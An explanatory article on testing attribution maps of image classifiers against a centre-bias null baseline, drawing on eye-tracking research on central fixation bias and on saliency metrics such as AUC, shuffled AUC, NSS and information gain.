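# Centre bias as a null baseline for attribution maps of vision models

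## What are attribution maps, and what would a centre baseline test?

An attribution map is a heat map that assigns each location in an image a share of responsibility for a vision model's output. Researchers compute these maps because an image classifier returns only a label and a score, which don't show which part of the image mattered. Engineers use the maps to debug networks, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a recommendation. Both uses assume that the bright areas reflect the content of the particular image. Centre bias, a map's tendency to concentrate near the middle whatever the image shows, would undermine that assumption.

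If a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and its attribution map highlights the middle of the picture, where the dog is, the map looks right. The same soft round blob pasted over the middle of every photograph in the collection would look just as right here, even though it contains no information about the classifier. This photograph alone can't show whether the map is more informative than the blob.

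Photographers often place their subject near the centre of the frame. *On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images* found that the distances of the main objects from the image centre follow a normal distribution, with no preferred direction. A round Gaussian blob at the centre is therefore a decent guess at the subject's position, even without looking at the image. People also tend to look towards the middle of pictures, so eye-tracking researchers began comparing their models' scores with the score of such a blob. A null baseline is a predictor that ignores image content, and a map must outscore it before its performance can be attributed to that content. A centre baseline is a null baseline that depends only on position, usually a Gaussian centred on the image.

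### Maps with one value per pixel

One of the earliest attribution methods rests on a simple analogy. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear classifier, which multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. There the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the method keeps the largest in absolute size:

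M(i, j) = maxₖ |∂S / ∂I(i, j, k)|

Here S is the score of the chosen class, I is the image, i and j are the pixel's row and column, and k runs over the colour channels. The result is a gradient map, in which a high value means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected that "such pixels correspond to the object location in the image". The formula does not guarantee this, because it measures sensitivity without referring to objects or correcting for any effect of position.

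A derivative can also be zero where a feature matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivatives along a straight line from a reference image, typically black, to the real one. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's real and reference values. The resulting attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the real and reference images.

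Gradient maps are speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reduces the speckle by adding random noise to an image many times, computing a map for each noisy copy and averaging the maps. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range worked well when judged by eye, and using more than 50 copies changed little. Averaging removes whatever differs between the maps, but a bias towards the centre that appeared in all of them would remain, so a cleaner map is not evidence against centre bias.

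### Convolution, padding, pooling and Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM starts from a deeper point in a convolutional network. A convolution slides a small window of weights, often three by three, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, which the next layer takes as its input. Because the weights are the same at every position, a convolution in principle treats all locations alike.

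The border breaks this symmetry. When the window is centred on a corner pixel, only four of its nine positions cover real pixels. Convolutions commonly use zero padding, which surrounds the image or feature map with zeros, so the other five weights are multiplied by zero. *Probing the Probes* (2025) cites earlier work by Kayhan and van Gemert, which found that padding lets convolutional networks encode absolute position. This effect can be large enough to harm a system's performance. *AdaSpot* (2026) describes a video model that selects one region of each frame for closer processing. With zero padding, its activations were weaker near the frame's edges, and the selector avoided the edges even when the tennis ball was there. The bias did not appear with replicate padding, which repeats the border values outward. This result concerns internal activations, so it is a reason to suspect a similar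 bias in attribution maps, but it does not measure one.

After the last convolution, many networks apply global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average. A final layer then weights these averages to produce the class scores. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that, because every location counts equally in an average, the derivative of the class score with respect to a final feature map is the same at every location. Any centre bias in such a network's gradient map must therefore arise as the gradient passes back through the earlier layers to the pixels.

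Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build their map at this last convolutional stage. They average the class score's derivative over each feature map to get one weight per map, add up the feature maps with those weights, and set negative values to zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Aₖ is the k-th feature map and αₖ is its weight. For VGG, a widely used classifier, the Grad-CAM map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph by interpolating between cells. Each αₖ is a single number for a whole feature map, so it weights every location equally. Any lean towards the middle in a Grad-CAM map therefore comes from the activations.

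The plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad usually give a value for every pixel, while Grad-CAM gives a coarse grid that looks smooth because it is enlarged. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, point out that Grad-CAM in its usual form also explains only the part of the network after the last convolution, which is easier than explaining all of it. When they ran methods at the same layer, the apparent gaps between some of them practically disappeared. A comparison with a centred blob could mislead in a similar way, because an enlarged 14 by 14 grid is already smooth like the blob, while a speckled gradient map is not.

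### Two meanings of "saliency", two of "baseline"

Much of the literature calls all of these pictures saliency maps, but the term had an earlier meaning. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, used it for a map of how conspicuous each location in a scene is. Without using a classifier, they computed 42 feature maps of intensity, colour and orientation contrast, combined them into one, and used its highest point to choose where attention would go next. Kümmerer, Bethge and Wallis (2022), in *DeepGaze III*, write that researchers soon applied the model to eye movements, and that many came to use "saliency" to mean predicting where people look. Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues still use the word that way in *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark*. Simonyan and colleagues, however, called the gradient map a "class saliency map", and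 Rebuffi and colleagues treat saliency and attribution as synonyms.

A gaze saliency model predicts where people look, whereas an attribution map is meant to explain a classifier. Researchers can test a gaze saliency model against a fixation map, which is a smoothed record of where people looked, measured with an eye tracker. They have no comparable test for attribution maps because no instrument records what a classifier relied on. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that none of the empirical tests they could think of would distinguish a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the model or an artefact of altering the image.

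*HumanVQA* (2026) places attribution maps of four vision-language models next to averaged gaze maps of three to five people, and plots the two on separate scales. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023) found that people's fixations leaned towards the centre even when nothing informative was there, while Grad-CAM maps showed no sign of this bias. That was an impression from looking at the maps, not a measured score, but it is enough to show that centre bias in attribution maps can't be inferred from centre bias in human gaze. Eye-tracking research can supply the test, but the test has to be run on attribution maps themselves.

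The word "baseline" can also mislead. In integrated gradients it means the reference image from which the calculation starts, and the choice of that image changes the map. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that with a black reference, the black parts of a killer whale receive no attribution because their difference from the reference is zero. For the same reason, a photograph with a black border gets a map with a blank border, whatever the network does with those pixels. The article tries blurred images and random noise as alternatives, but each has drawbacks.

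A null baseline is a rival map, unrelated to the starting image of integrated gradients. It takes no part in computing the attribution and never passes through the network. Kümmerer and colleagues use "baseline" in this sense when they mention a "saccadic flow baseline", a model of habitual eye movements that does not depend on image content. From here on, "reference input" means the starting image, and "baseline" means the rival map.

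### Two questions for the null

A centre baseline tests whether an attribution map predicts a target better than position alone does. The target may be an object's outline, a set of fixations or anything else with a known location. A common version of the test is the pointing game, which counts a hit when a map's highest point falls on the named object. Suppose the object covers the exact centre in 60 out of 100 photographs. A map that always peaks at the centre then scores 60 without using the images. An attribution method that scores 65 should be judged on its five-point lead over that baseline.

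The raw score alone can mislead. Simonyan and colleagues turned gradient maps into bounding boxes for a localisation contest and got an error of 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner and 50.0 percent for their own entry of the year before. Those figures compare trained systems only with each other. A fixed box in the middle of every picture would show how much of the success came from photographers placing their subjects near the centre. Gaze researchers can build this correction into the score. For example, *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) takes its comparison points from gaze on other images, which has the same centre bias, so marking the middle does not improve a map's score.

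*How much of the map changes when the image changes?* Answering this requires no target. In *Visual Saliency Prediction and Evaluation across Different Perceptual Tasks*, Rahman and Bruce (2015) rescaled the maps of 12 gaze saliency models to the same mean and spread, then averaged each model's maps over many images. GBVS had a strong built-in centre bias relative to the others, and AWS leaned towards the periphery. The average of a method's maps over other images can also serve as a rival predictor, called a mean-map baseline. It can catch patterns that a round Gaussian would miss, such as a dark frame or a bright lower half.

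A centred average doesn't prove that the maps are biased, though, because accurate maps will also have a centred average if most of the photographs have their subject in the middle. Moving the subject away from the centre helps separate the two explanations. *AIM* (2025), which describes a classifier that learns masks over the relevant parts of an image, did this with bird photographs to check whether its masks were simply centred. It cropped each photograph again around a random point away from the bird's middle. A mask that reflects content should move with the bird. However, a shifted crop can cut off the body and leave only the legs.

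Another test keeps the image fixed and changes the class. Selvaraju and colleagues use a photograph of a cat and a dog. Grad-CAM highlights the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog", while guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, gives nearly identical maps for both. A fixed blob would fail this test because it is the same for every class. Passing the test shows that a map depends on something besides position, but not how much.

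The two questions can have different answers. A map that traces background texture changes with every photograph, but it may locate the dog less accurately than the centred blob does. On a collection of neatly centred portraits, a map that hardly changes may score very well. Reporting only one result would make one of these maps look better than it is.

Whatever its result, a centre baseline test doesn't show why a map favours the centre. *When Random Saliency Looks Trained* (2026) reports centred maps even from convolutional networks with random weights, where training cannot be the cause. But a trained model may depend more on the middle of its input. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) decomposed the image representation of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, for a dog placed at the centre and then off-centre. Concepts related to "dog" had weight in the decomposition when the dog was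 centred and disappeared when it was off-centre. For such a model, an attribution map that fades towards the edges could be accurate.

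## Why do people look at the centre of pictures?

In a typical eye-tracking experiment, a person sits with their chin on a support and looks at a small cross in the middle of a computer screen. A photograph then replaces the cross. Five things are now at roughly the same spot: the photograph's subject, the middle of the image, the middle of the screen, the starting point of the eyes and the direction straight ahead. If the person's fixations (the pauses during which the eyes rest on one place) cluster there, any of the five could be the reason, so researchers had to separate them to find the cause.

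### Image features and the starting point

One explanation is that photographers tend to put their subject in the centre, which is known as photographer bias. People who look at whatever is interesting would then look at the middle even if they had no preference for it. Another explanation is that viewers start in the middle because they are shown a fixation cross there before the picture. Saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes between fixations, are mostly short, so the eyes tend to stay near where they started.

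Tatler (2007), in *The central fixation bias in scene viewing*, tested whether image features or where the eyes started could explain the bias. Some viewers looked freely at photographs from a set of 120 indoor and outdoor scenes, and others searched them for a target. Each trial began with the eyes at a random point on a circle around the image centre. Tatler then grouped the photographs by where their features, such as edges and contrast, were concentrated. Viewers still favoured the middle when the features lay mostly to one side, and the starting point did not explain the bias either. Searching drew fixations slightly towards the features, but the central bias remained.

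The experiment shows that neither features nor the starting point is enough to produce the bias, but it does not rule out photographer bias, because edges and contrast do not always coincide with interesting content. A photograph can have a busy hedge on the left and a face in the middle. Tatler suggested that the middle may be the best place from which to take in a scene, or a convenient place to start exploring it. The eyes may also tend to return to a central position in their sockets.

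### How much of the bias is independent of content?

In *The impact of content-independent mechanisms on guiding attention*, Tseng, Carmi and colleagues (2007) controlled how scenes were framed by filming their own videos. In some, the camera followed a main actor, which kept the most interesting thing near the middle. In others, it panned across the scene at a fixed speed. They then used a computer model of visual conspicuity to divide both groups into clips with and without conspicuous features concentrated near the middle. Twelve young adults watched the clips freely, making 12,132 saccades. The study scored centre bias from 0, for saccades that land evenly over the screen, to 100, for saccades that all land at its centre.

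| | Conspicuous features centred | Conspicuous features not centred |
|---|---|---|
| Camera follows an actor | 45.26 | 41.61 |
| Camera pans at a fixed speed | 38.26 | 38.07 |

The bias was well above zero in every condition. The lowest score was 84 percent of the highest (38.07 / 45.26), and Tseng and colleagues concluded that factors independent of content could explain that much of the largest bias they observed. They suggested the experimental set-up (including the chin rest and the central position of the eyes when people look straight ahead) and a strategy of staying near the middle to keep saccades short.

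This figure is a ratio of two average scores, not a share of the variance. It is also based on the assumption that all the bias left in the lowest condition is independent of content, although an interesting object could still cross the middle of a panning shot. The scores also can't be split into separate contributions from each cause. Following an actor alone raised the bias by 3.5 points and centring the conspicuous features alone raised it by only 0.2, which is within the measurement error, but the two together raised it by 7.2.

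The same group's later paper puts more weight on content. Tseng, Carmi and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying center bias of observers in free viewing of dynamic natural scenes*, showed 17 people 40 video clips that cut to a new scene every two to four seconds. Five other people rated the photographer bias. The paper also examined four further causes:

- a preference for short saccades
- a strategy of looking at the middle when a new scene appears
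- "orbital reserve", or keeping the eyes near the middle of their sockets so that they can turn in any direction
- the centre of the screen

Central gaze correlated strongly with photographer bias, and strategy mattered just after a cut. The other three causes contributed little.

Both results can be true, because a correlation describes how gaze changes as content becomes more centred, and adding a constant 38 points of bias to every clip would not change it. But the 2009 paper found little effect of the screen centre or of eye position in the socket, which are the kinds of cause a laboratory set-up would introduce. The 84 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that the set-up produces most of the bias.

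### The centre of the picture and the centre of the screen

Bindemann (2010), in *Scene and screen center bias early eye movements in scene viewing*, asked people to search for a person in scenes shown either in the middle of the screen or off to one side. Their early eye movements showed separate biases towards the middle of the scene and the middle of the screen. A second experiment found that the visual conspicuity of the display itself could not explain the screen bias, which Bindemann called a potential artefact in experiments on visual perception.

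The shift was small, however. Mairon and Ben-Shahar (2025), in *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display*, point out that Bindemann's scenes were about 22 degrees of visual angle wide and moved by only 3.7 degrees. (A thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees.) The middle of the screen therefore always lay inside the picture. Mairon and Ben-Shahar used a larger screen, smaller pictures and nine starting points. They placed the centre of each picture 3.4, 6.8 or 10.2 degrees to the left or right of the starting point, so some pictures did not cover the middle of the screen.

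Twenty students viewed 360 photographs this way. The first saccade usually landed a little short of the picture's centre, and it fell further short when the eyes had further to move. By the second fixation, the average horizontal position was within half a degree of the picture's centre, wherever the picture was. Bindemann's screen effect may therefore have arisen because the eyes stopped short on a long movement, and not because the middle of the screen attracted them, though Mairon and Ben-Shahar don't rule out a real effect of the screen. They also used ordinary photographs, in which the subject is often central, so their experiment can't show whether people looked at the middle of the picture because it was the middle or because the subject was there.

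In *Which Geometric Center Drives Center Bias in Free Viewing?*, Wassan-Aklilu and Ben-Shahar (2026) masked photographs so that only an irregular polygon was visible. The usual definitions of "centre" all give the same point in a rectangle, but they differ in a lopsided shape. In a pilot experiment with 20 people, the first fixation after the starting cue followed the polygon's geometry, not the monitor's centre or the image content. Four definitions of the polygon's centre predicted the location of that fixation almost equally well.

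A second experiment, with 25 people, used 13 polygons designed to separate four possible centres of the visible shape. Fixations landed closer to the centre of mass, the point where a cardboard cut-out of the shape would balance, than to the centre of the box around the shape, of its convex hull (the outline a rubber band would make around it) or of a circle drawn inside it. Image structure and meaning still had some influence, and the conference abstract does not give the size of the differences. If the result holds, a centre baseline for human gaze on a partly masked picture should be placed at the centre of mass of the visible part, which may be some way from the middle of the frame.

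Mueller, Grimm and Einhäuser (2025) provide further evidence against a purely mechanical explanation in *No robust evidence for an effect of head-movement propensity on central bias*. Some people habitually turn their heads to look at something off to the side, while others mostly move their eyes. A chin rest should constrain the first group more, which might keep their gaze closer to the middle. The study found no robust link between this habit and central bias, but each person's bias did scale with the size of the image.

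### The first two seconds

Pictures in a laboratory appear suddenly, which scenes in daily life rarely do. Rothkegel, Trukenbrod and colleagues (2016) used Tatler's 120 photographs to test whether this sudden appearance affects the central fixation bias, in *The temporal evolution of the central fixation bias in scene viewing*. They left the fixation cross on the picture for a set time after it appeared, and told viewers to keep looking at the cross until it vanished. Anyone who looked away too early saw a screen of noise and had to start the trial again.

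In the first experiment, 40 people started near the left or right edge of the screen, with delays of 0, 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds. Early gaze was closest to the centre with no delay. A delay of 125 milliseconds weakened the bias, 250 milliseconds weakened it further, and longer delays added little. The bias also weakened when people started from a ring around the centre and, in a small experiment with ten people, from the centre itself. Another experiment used delays between 0 and 125 milliseconds in steps of 25. The delay itself had no significant effect in that experiment, but the time people took to make their first saccade did. Across the four experiments combined, later first saccades landed farther from the centre, up to about 400 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

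This last relation is a correlation, because viewers moved when they were ready, within the limits of the delay. Waiting also gives them more time to see what is in the picture. Rothkegel and colleagues leave open whether the early bias is an automatic reaction to the sudden appearance of an image or a quick look at the middle to get the gist of the scene.

They also compared the recordings with eye movements simulated by five models. Only one model reproduced both the early move towards the middle and its dependence on the timing of the first saccade. That model began with extra activation at the centre, which then faded, but its initial bias was still too weak.

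After about two seconds, the fixations looked like random draws from the overall map of where people had looked on each image. A model using only a centred Gaussian predicted the earliest fixations about as well as that map did. For later fixations, the Gaussian model's advantage over a uniform guess fell towards zero. A centre baseline's score on human gaze therefore depends partly on how long each picture stayed on the screen. The baseline will be harder to beat in a one-second trial than in a five-second trial, because the shorter trial contains mostly early, central fixations.

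### Tasks and everyday life

The early bias also doesn't seem to depend on the viewer's task. In *Task-dependence in scene perception*, Backhaus, Engbert and colleagues (2020) had 32 students stand in front of a large projector screen wearing eye-tracking glasses, free to move their heads. The four tasks were to count the people in a picture, count the animals, guess the time of day and guess the country. The fixation cross appeared at one of 15 positions, so the eyes did not always start in the middle.

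Backhaus and colleagues found that the first fixations went towards the centre equally strongly in all four tasks. From about 400 milliseconds onwards, the strength of the bias depended on the task. The bias levelled off after one to two seconds. A chin rest is therefore not necessary for the effect. The pictures still appeared suddenly, though, so the experiment kept at least one artificial feature of the laboratory.

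Central bias also appears when people have no picture in front of them. Backhaus and colleagues describe earlier work by 't Hart and colleagues, who recorded people's gaze as they explored indoor and outdoor places and later showed the head-camera footage in a laboratory. The bias was strongest when viewers saw isolated still frames, which is consistent with the sudden appearance of an image drawing gaze to the centre. *The Central Bias in Day-to-Day Viewing* (Ioannidou, Hermens and Hodgson, 2016) analysed the gaze of 42 people as they walked through a building, made tea and sorted playing cards. Their gaze stayed near the middle of the head camera's image in all three activities, with no measurable effect of the task.

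The centre of this camera's image differs from the centre of a photograph, because the camera turns with the head and the wearer can't see the image's edges. A central gaze here means the eyes were pointing roughly straight ahead in their sockets, perhaps because the person had already turned to face what they wanted to see. The tracker lost about 17 percent of the samples, mostly after people had looked down, so the true spread of gaze was probably somewhat wider. The everyday results are evidence that people prefer to keep their eyes centred in the head, but not that they prefer to look at the middle of photographs.

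*Weighting the factors affecting attention guidance during free viewing and visual search* (2022) describes centre bias as probably a mixture of many weak biases. A mixture fits these experiments better than any single cause, although the first eye movement towards a newly shown picture has a strong effect by itself.

### Possible counterparts in a vision model

All of these experiments measured people. A standard image classifier receives the whole image at once, so it has no first saccade and no bias that fades over two seconds. It also has no eye or head position that could bias it towards the centre. The counterparts in the last column of the table are therefore only analogies that suggest where a centre bias in a model might come from.

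| Cause in people | Main evidence | Possible counterpart in a vision model (analogy only) |
|---|---|---|
| Centred content | Gaze correlates with photographer bias (Tseng and colleagues, 2009), but central bias persists when image features lie to one side (Tatler) | Training photographs with the labelled object in the middle |
| Viewing strategy | Early gaze goes to the middle in every task (Backhaus and colleagues), and less so after a delay (Rothkegel and colleagues) | A learned reliance on the middle of the input |
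| Apparatus | A separate pull towards the screen centre (Bindemann), which may partly reflect the distance from the starting point (Mairon and Ben-Shahar) | Zero padding, or other processing that treats the edges differently from the middle |

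## How is a map scored against a centre baseline?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether contrast attracts the eye. They could measure the contrast where people looked in a set of photographs and compare it with the contrast at control locations scattered evenly over the same photographs. If the places people looked had more contrast, it would seem that contrast drew their eyes there.

Position could produce the same result. Because of photographer bias, the middle of a picture often has more contrast, and people tend to look there anyway. Viewers who ignored contrast and always looked near the centre would still land on more of it than evenly scattered points, many of which fall on sky or floor. Clarke and Tatler (2014) point out in *Deriving an appropriate baseline for describing fixation behaviour* that a comparison with uniform controls mixes the effect of image properties with viewing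 habits unrelated to the image. A test of attribution maps has the same flaw if it compares a map's values on the labelled object with its values at pixels drawn evenly from the whole photograph.

The remedy is to draw the control locations from a distribution that leans towards the centre as much as the targets do.

### Building the control

The simplest control of this kind is a fixed Gaussian, centred on the image and often stretched to the image's proportions. It requires no eye-tracking data, but fixations may not spread out in the same proportions as the frame. Researchers can instead fit the Gaussian's width to recorded fixations. They can also skip the Gaussian and measure the contrast (or the map's value) in the test picture at the places where the same viewer looked in other pictures. This control accounts for personal habits, such as a preference for the left side, but it needs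 many recordings from each person.

Clarke and Tatler compared five central Gaussians on ten collections of eye movements. Each collection covered 3 to 30 people and 48 to 1,003 pictures, and the tasks included free viewing, visual search, naming objects and memorising scenes. They dropped the first fixation of every trial because it began before the picture appeared. They then rescaled the coordinates so that half the image's width equals 1. In a 4:3 picture, x runs from −1 to 1 and y from −0.75 to 0.75.

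The average fixation lay at the centre of the image, with no pull towards the lower half, where photographs usually have more content. Clarke and Tatler therefore centred all five Gaussians at (0, 0) and varied only the covariance matrix, which sets how far a Gaussian spreads in each direction:

Σ = [σ², 0; 0, νσ²]

Here σ² is the horizontal variance and ν is the ratio of vertical to horizontal variance. Each Gaussian was scored on how well it separated the real fixations from an equal number of evenly scattered points. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a real fixation gets a higher value than a scattered point, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

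| Baseline | Horizontal variance σ² | Ratio ν | Average AUC gain over the round Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | Fitted to each dataset | 1 | – |
| Image proportions | Fitted to each dataset | 0.75 (0.8 for one dataset) | 0.010 |
| Fitted to the experiment | Fitted to each dataset | Fitted to each dataset | 0.024 |
| Fitted to the viewer | Fitted to each person | Fitted to each person | 0.025 |
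| Proposed fixed Gaussian | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.020 |

In every dataset, the best value of ν was lower than the image's proportions would suggest. It averaged 0.45, so fixations form a flatter ellipse than one with the frame's proportions. The fixed Gaussian, which uses this average, scored between 0.597 and 0.820 on the ten datasets. Because it is the same for every picture, its scores depend only on where people fixate in the frame. The four lowest scores came from search and memory tasks.

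The paper gives σ² as 0.22 in its results and 0.23 in its discussion. The discrepancy hardly matters, because on a picture 1,024 pixels wide the horizontal standard deviation would be 240 pixels with the first value and 246 with the second. The Gaussian's shape matters more, since replacing one that follows the image's proportions with the proposed Gaussian raises the AUC by 0.010 on average. That is noticeable when a gaze model beats the centre baseline by only 0.02 or 0.03.

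Fitting a separate Gaussian to each viewer was barely better than fitting one to the whole experiment. With fewer than about 15 trials per person, the per-viewer Gaussians did worse than the fixed Gaussian because their estimates became noisy. The fixed Gaussian scored clearly lower than the fitted ones (0.703 against 0.729 and 0.732) on a dataset in which people searched street scenes for pedestrians and so looked along a horizontal band. It is also too wide for short trials, since early fixations are the most central. For trials with fewer than ten fixations, Clarke and Tatler recommend σ² = 0.23 − 0.29/n, where n is the number of fixations per trial. This formula can't be used for a single fixation, because it gives a negative variance when n = 1.

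An ordinary Gaussian also places some of its probability outside the picture, where no fixation can count. In *The saccadic flow baseline*, Clarke, Stainer and colleagues (2017) cut the Gaussian off at the image border and refitted it to eight of the ten datasets. The variances rose to 0.32 horizontally and 0.144 vertically, but their ratio was still 0.45. They then compared the likelihood of real fixations under this Gaussian, the 2014 one and a uniform distribution. In some visual search datasets, the likelihood was highest under the uniform distribution. These included the dataset on which the fixed Gaussian had an AUC of 0.597. The two results are compatible, because a Gaussian can correctly rank the middle above the edges and still exaggerate how much more likely the middle is. A centre baseline is therefore not always the harder null to beat, so it is worth scoring a uniform one as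 well.

The saccadic flow in the paper's title is a stricter null that predicts each fixation from the location of the previous one. It beat both central Gaussians throughout, but it has no obvious use for an attribution map, which contains no sequence of fixations.

More recent gaze research usually estimates the baseline's shape from data. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) builds the centre baseline for each image by smoothing the fixations on all the other images in the dataset. It leaves out the image's own fixations because the baseline is scored on how well it predicts them. *DeepGaze III*, by Kümmerer and colleagues, adds a small uniform component to a baseline of this kind so that no location has a probability close to zero.

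### Ranking scores: AUC and shuffled AUC

A metric turns the comparison between a map and the true locations into a number. For a map m, a randomly chosen target location x⁺ and a randomly chosen control location x⁻,

AUC = P[m(x⁺) > m(x⁻)] + ½ P[m(x⁺) = m(x⁻)]

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of targets above a threshold against the share of controls above it, as the threshold falls from the map's highest value to its lowest. In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2018) prove that this area equals the success rate of using the map to tell which of two locations is the target and which is the control. AUC depends only on the order of the map's values, so squaring every value of a positive map changes its appearance a good deal but leaves its AUC unchanged.

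Standard AUC takes its controls evenly from across the image, so it has the weakness described above. Shuffled AUC, which Rahman and Bruce credit to Zhang and colleagues, uses the same formula but takes its controls from fixations on other images. These controls share the targets' centre bias, so a map that marks only the centre scores about 0.5.

Ties need careful handling in both versions. In *Revisiting Saliency Metrics*, Jia and Bruce (2020) rounded an example map to three values and got an AUC of 0.573. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to break the ties raised it to 0.774. Under the formula above, random tie-breaking would not change the expected score, so the jump reflects how common software handles ties. Grad-CAM maps would have this problem too, because they contain exact zeros.

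### Scores that use the map's values

Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) measures how bright the map is at the targets, in standard deviations above the map's own average:

NSS = (1/N) Σᵢ (m(xᵢ) − μ) / σ

N is the number of targets, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the map over all pixels. Correlation (CC) compares the map with a whole fixation map q instead of separate points:

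CC = cov(m, q) / (σₘ σ_q)

Here cov is the covariance over pixels, and σₘ and σ_q are the standard deviations of the two maps. Brightening the map evenly or increasing its contrast by a constant factor changes neither score. Both scores fall when the map is bright in the wrong places, whereas faint errors have little effect on AUC, and both give a centred blob full credit for centre bias.

In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) scored several simple predictors on 300 photographs, which 39 people had each viewed for two seconds. Their centre prior is a Gaussian stretched to the image's proportions. The "permutation control" is the fixation map of another, randomly chosen image. "One viewer" uses one person's fixation map to predict everyone else's, and "unlimited viewers" is an estimate of the best achievable score. The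 last column gives the information gain over the centre prior, in bits.

| Predictor | CC | NSS | AUC | Shuffled AUC | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited viewers | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.50 |
| One viewer | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | −8.49 |
| Centre prior | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Permutation control | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −6.90 |
| Uniform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.24 |

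The centre prior's AUC is within 0.02 of the score for a real person who looked at the picture. The prior covers two-thirds of the distance from a uniform map's score to the ceiling on AUC, 28 percent on NSS, and about 3 percent on shuffled AUC. A map can therefore reach an AUC of 0.78 on these photographs without any information about their content, so that score alone doesn't show that the map is good.

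### Information gain

Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2014), in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?*, proposed a score that has the baseline built into it. It treats the map as a probability distribution, with values that are never negative and add up to 1. Information gain is then the average logarithm of the ratio between the map's probability and the baseline's at the true locations:

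IG = (1/N) Σᵢ [log₂ p(xᵢ | Iᵢ) − log₂ b(xᵢ)]

Here p(xᵢ | Iᵢ) is the probability that the map for image Iᵢ assigns to the target location xᵢ, and b(xᵢ) is the baseline's probability for the same location. A gain of 1 bit means the map's probability at the targets was twice the baseline's, on geometric average, and a gain of 0 means the map did no better than the baseline.

In an image with five positions in a row, for example, the centre prior might be (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) and the attribution map (0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10). A uniform baseline would give each position 0.2.

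| Target at position | Gain over uniform (bits) | Gain over the centre prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

If the target is at position 3, the map scores 1 bit over the uniform baseline, because 0.40 is twice 0.20. It scores 0 bits over the centre prior, which also assigns 0.40 to that position. If the target is at position 4, the map scores log₂(0.30/0.20) = 0.58 bits over both baselines, because both assign 0.20 to that position. The score over uniform is higher when the target is at position 3, but only a target at position 4 is evidence that the map contains information besides position.

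The average gains over the two baselines can even have opposite signs. Suppose that over many pictures the targets are distributed exactly as the centre prior predicts, while the map stays the same. On average, the map would score 0.13 bits above the uniform baseline but 0.07 bits below the centre prior, so a study that used only uniform controls would report a success.

Kümmerer and colleagues (2014) estimated the total spatial information in people's fixations on 463 photographs. Their best estimate, based on other viewers' fixations on the same picture, was 2.1 bits above a uniform distribution. (Always naming the correct quarter of the picture would score 2 bits.) A baseline built from the fixations on all other pictures scored 0.89 bits, or 42 percent of the total. Only the remaining 1.2 bits can distinguish a model with knowledge of the image from one without.

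Those two figures also provide a scale. *Moving Forward with Video Saliency* (2026) reports the share of the available gain that a model achieves, where L is the average log-probability at the true locations and "viewers" refers to the prediction from other people:

share = (L_model − L_centre) / (L_viewers − L_centre)

The denominator varies between datasets, and AUC does not measure it. Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge scored the prediction from other viewers on five datasets. On CAT2000, it had an AUC of 0.885 and gained 0.49 bits over the centre baseline. On DAEMONS, its AUC was lower, at 0.850, but it gained 1.35 bits. Ranking these two datasets by AUC would therefore give the wrong order for how much the image content adds.

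The estimate of the ceiling is uncertain. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, note that the best gaze models now match or exceed the usual estimates on several benchmarks, so those estimates are too low. Their improved method raised the estimate for a typical image by 5 to 15 percent. A higher ceiling lowers a model's share of the available gain but does not change its gain in bits. CC is affected more because its target is the smoothed fixation map, so a different way of smoothing changes every model's score and can change their ranking.

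A serious practical weakness of information gain is that a few fixations where a map is zero can dominate its score. In the table of simple predictors, one viewer's fixation map scores −8.49 bits, far below a uniform map, although it beats the centre prior on the four other metrics. The map is zero wherever that person did not look, and a probability of zero means that nobody could ever look there. Bylinskii and colleagues add a tiny constant to keep the logarithm finite, but each fixation on a zero still contributes about −52 bits before the baseline's term is subtracted. The large negative score is therefore a poor guide to whether the map's bright areas are in the right places.

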